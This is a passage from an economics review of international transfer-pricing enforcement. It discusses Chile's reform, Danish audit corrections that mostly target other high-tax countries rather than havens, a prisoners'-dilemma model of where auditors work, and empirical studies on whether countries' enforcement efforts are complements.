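Chile's adoption of the OECD's standards also helped the consultants, because the large accounting firms could bring in people from Argentina, Colombia and Venezuela who already knew similar rules. In a companion paper, Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato find that transfer-pricing consulting also grew after strong reforms in other countries. An agreement that only spread the same reporting duties to more countries might have the same effect. An agreement to share the affiliates' books would be harder for advisers to offset, because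 it would give auditors evidence that the firm hadn't prepared for them.

Chile's reform matters for the game between governments because a country can free-ride only on enforcement that works. If Chile's extra effort left E unchanged, its neighbours gained nothing from it. We would expect the same result under strong complementarity, since the havens did nothing to match Chile's effort. We can't tell from the Chilean data whether the reform failed for that reason or because of the consultants.

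### Whose profit tax authorities pursue

A government can also hire more auditors without making it harder to shift profit to low-tax countries, if the auditors work on something else. *Externalities in International Tax Enforcement* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2020) uses confidential records of every transfer-price correction that the Danish tax authority made in 2008, 2014 and 2015. The 185 corrections added an average of €1.5 billion a year to the profit that Denmark taxed.

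| Danish corrections | |
|---|---|
| Share of cases involving other high-tax countries | about 75% |
| Share of the corrected profit | 82% |
| Profit brought back from havens each year | €266 million |
| Estimated profit shifted to havens each year | €2,670 million |
| Extra tax for Denmark each year | €315 million |
| Tax lost by other countries each year, if they accept every correction | €333 million |

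If the other countries accepted every correction, the firms would pay slightly less tax in total, because most of the profit would come from countries with higher tax rates than Denmark's. This pattern partly reflects where Danish firms do business. If the authority had picked foreign affiliates at random, the other country's tax rate would have been 2.3 percentage points above Denmark's on average. In the cases it pursued, the difference was 4.1 points.

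The pattern extends beyond Denmark. In a 2014 survey by the accounting firm EY, tax authorities in 26 large economies named the United States, Germany and Japan most often as the main targets of their corrections. None put Ireland among its top three, although Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that it attracts more shifted profit than any other country. Data on treaty disputes also show few cases against havens, but they are weaker evidence because a firm has little reason to ask for relief from double taxation if it paid the haven almost no tax.

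Tørsløv and colleagues attribute this to the authorities' incentives. Denmark's tax rate is 22 percent, so each euro of profit it reclaims brings in 22 cents, whether the profit was booked in Sweden or Bermuda. Profit booked in Sweden is easier to reclaim. Sweden's rate is also 22 percent, so the correction doesn't change the firm's total tax and the firm has little reason to resist. The two governments also have procedures for settling the matter. A firm that would lose a tax saving in Bermuda has more reason to resist, and in Denmark firms were 50 percent more likely to appeal to the courts when a correction involved a haven.

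The published version of the paper (Tørsløv and colleagues, 2023) keeps the central claim that these cases crowd out work on havens. The model in the 2020 version shows how. Suppose firms that aren't trying to avoid tax make pricing mistakes, spread evenly between €10 in Denmark's favour and €10 against it. The authority has time to correct one transaction in five, so it corrects the largest mistakes against Denmark, down to €6. On average, 90 percent of such a correction remains after negotiation, so the smallest one brings back €5.40 of profit.

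Now suppose only 60 percent of a correction against a haven survives. A firm can overpay its affiliate in the haven by up to €9 before the authority finds it worth pursuing, because 60 percent of €9 is €5.40. If the authority had enough staff to correct 35 percent of transactions, the safe amount would fall to €4.50. If it could correct half, it would have time for every mistake against Denmark, and the firm could no longer shift profit safely.

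Better dispute procedures have the opposite effect in this model. If they raise the share that survives between high-tax countries from 70 to 90 percent, the amount a firm can safely send to the haven rises from €7 to €9. This is a problem for any government that wants reliable dispute settlement before it agrees to stricter rules. But the result assumes a fixed number of auditors, and good procedures might also free some of them by settling cases faster.

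A minimum tax can weaken the incentive to pursue havens further. If Denmark already collects a 15 percent top-up on profit that its own multinationals report in a haven, moving a euro of that profit home brings in only 7 cents more. If the haven charges the top-up itself, Denmark gains the full 22 cents.

The Danish records show only what the authority first demanded, and negotiations usually reduce a claim by about 30 percent. Tørsløv and colleagues also treat most of the mispricing between high-tax countries as accidental. But a firm could have a tax reason for it, such as an affiliate in the other country with losses to set against the profit. The other country would then lose less tax than they estimate.

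### What a two-country model leaves out

In Hindriks and Nishimura's basic model, any enforcement effort makes it harder to shift profit to the low-tax country. The Danish evidence suggests that real governments spend much of their enforcement budgets on claims against other high-tax countries. If so, a government's audit budget is a poor measure of its contribution to E.

Adding a tax haven to the game changes it. Suppose two high-tax countries, A and B, each have one team of auditors, which can either take €10 million in tax from the other country or recover €6 million from the haven. The numbers are invented, and A's result is listed first.

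| | B pursues the haven | B pursues A |
|---|---|---|
| A pursues the haven | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| A pursues B | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma in which defecting means pursuing the other country's revenue. Tørsløv and colleagues describe a similar arms race, in which high-tax countries invest in taking profit from each other and collect no more tax in total.

The dilemma exists only because the neighbour is a more profitable target than the haven. If a team of auditors could recover €11 million from the haven, both countries would target it without any agreement. Otherwise they need to agree on where their auditors work, and agreeing only to hire more auditors could make matters worse. Unlike a deal between a high-tax and a low-tax country, an agreement on where auditors work doesn't need the low-tax country's consent.

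### Other evidence on rules adopted by one country

Other studies give more support to the idea that one country's rules can reduce profit shifting. In their 2023 version, Bustos and colleagues describe work by Lohse and Riedel (2013), who found that European multinationals' reported earnings were less sensitive to tax rates in countries that required transfer-pricing documents. Chen and Hindriks cite Riedel, Zinn and Hofmann (2015) and two other works for the conclusion that stricter enforcement limits profit shifting. If this is right, one country's effort raises E, and its neighbours can free-ride on it.

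The results for Europe and Chile could both be right. Many European countries introduced documentation rules within a few years of each other, so a firm there often faced stricter rules at both ends of a transaction. If countries' rules are complementary, that would make each country's rules more effective than Chile's were. The results may also differ because the European work measures reported earnings across many countries, while the Chilean study measures payments and tax in one.

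Results were also disappointing in South Africa, where Wier (2020) found no significant fall in the mispricing of traded goods after an OECD-style reform. In Ecuador, however, Brounstein (2023) found that a tax on financial transactions significantly reduced dividends paid to recipients in tax havens. Such a tax leaves advisers less to dispute because it doesn't require an arm's length price. But firms pay dividends out of profit that has already been taxed, so the result provides little evidence about transfer prices.

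Hindriks and Nishimura also cite Klassen and Laplante (2012), who found that profit shifting in a country depends on the other country's enforcement as well as its own. This supports the idea of a joint enforcement level. It doesn't show whether the two countries' efforts add together or whether each is effective only when combined with the other, because the other country's effort matters in both cases.

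### Do governments respond to each other's enforcement?

The additive model gives governments no reason to respond to each other, so evidence that they do would count against it. Chen and Hindriks cite Zinn and colleagues (2014) and Riedel and colleagues (2015) as evidence that countries tighten transfer-pricing rules when others do, and infer that enforcement efforts are complements. Durán-Cabré and colleagues' study of Spanish audits also suggests this.

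The inference is weak, because governments can move together without responding to each other. The OECD spent years urging its members to require transfer-pricing documents, and Chile's reform followed the OECD's guidelines. Chile tightened its rules after many of its trading partners did. It may have been responding to their enforcement, or it may only have wanted to meet the OECD's standards. A financial crisis that leaves governments short of money could also lead them all to hire auditors at once. The order in which governments acted doesn't show whether they were responding to each other, since some are slower to carry out the same recommendation.

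Even a genuine response does not prove that the two countries' efforts are complements. If German auditors start claiming profit that firms report in France, the French authority has a reason to hire auditors to defend its revenue. Enforcement would rise in both countries, as complementarity predicts, but it would rise because the countries were competing for revenue, and havens might lose nothing.

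A better test would use an event that reduces enforcement in one country for reasons unrelated to the other, such as a court ruling that limits auditors' powers. Researchers could then measure how much revenue each audit recovers in the neighbouring country. If the two countries' efforts are complements, the neighbour's audits should recover less, because its auditors get less help from the other side. If neither country's effort affects what the other's achieves, the amount shouldn't change. If the two authorities were mainly competing to tax the same profit, the neighbour's audits might recover more, because the other side is less able to resist. This test would require records that follow each case to its final settlement, which are hard to obtain. Even with access to the Danish authority's internal files, Tørsløv and colleagues couldn't link its corrections to the appeals and negotiations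 that followed.
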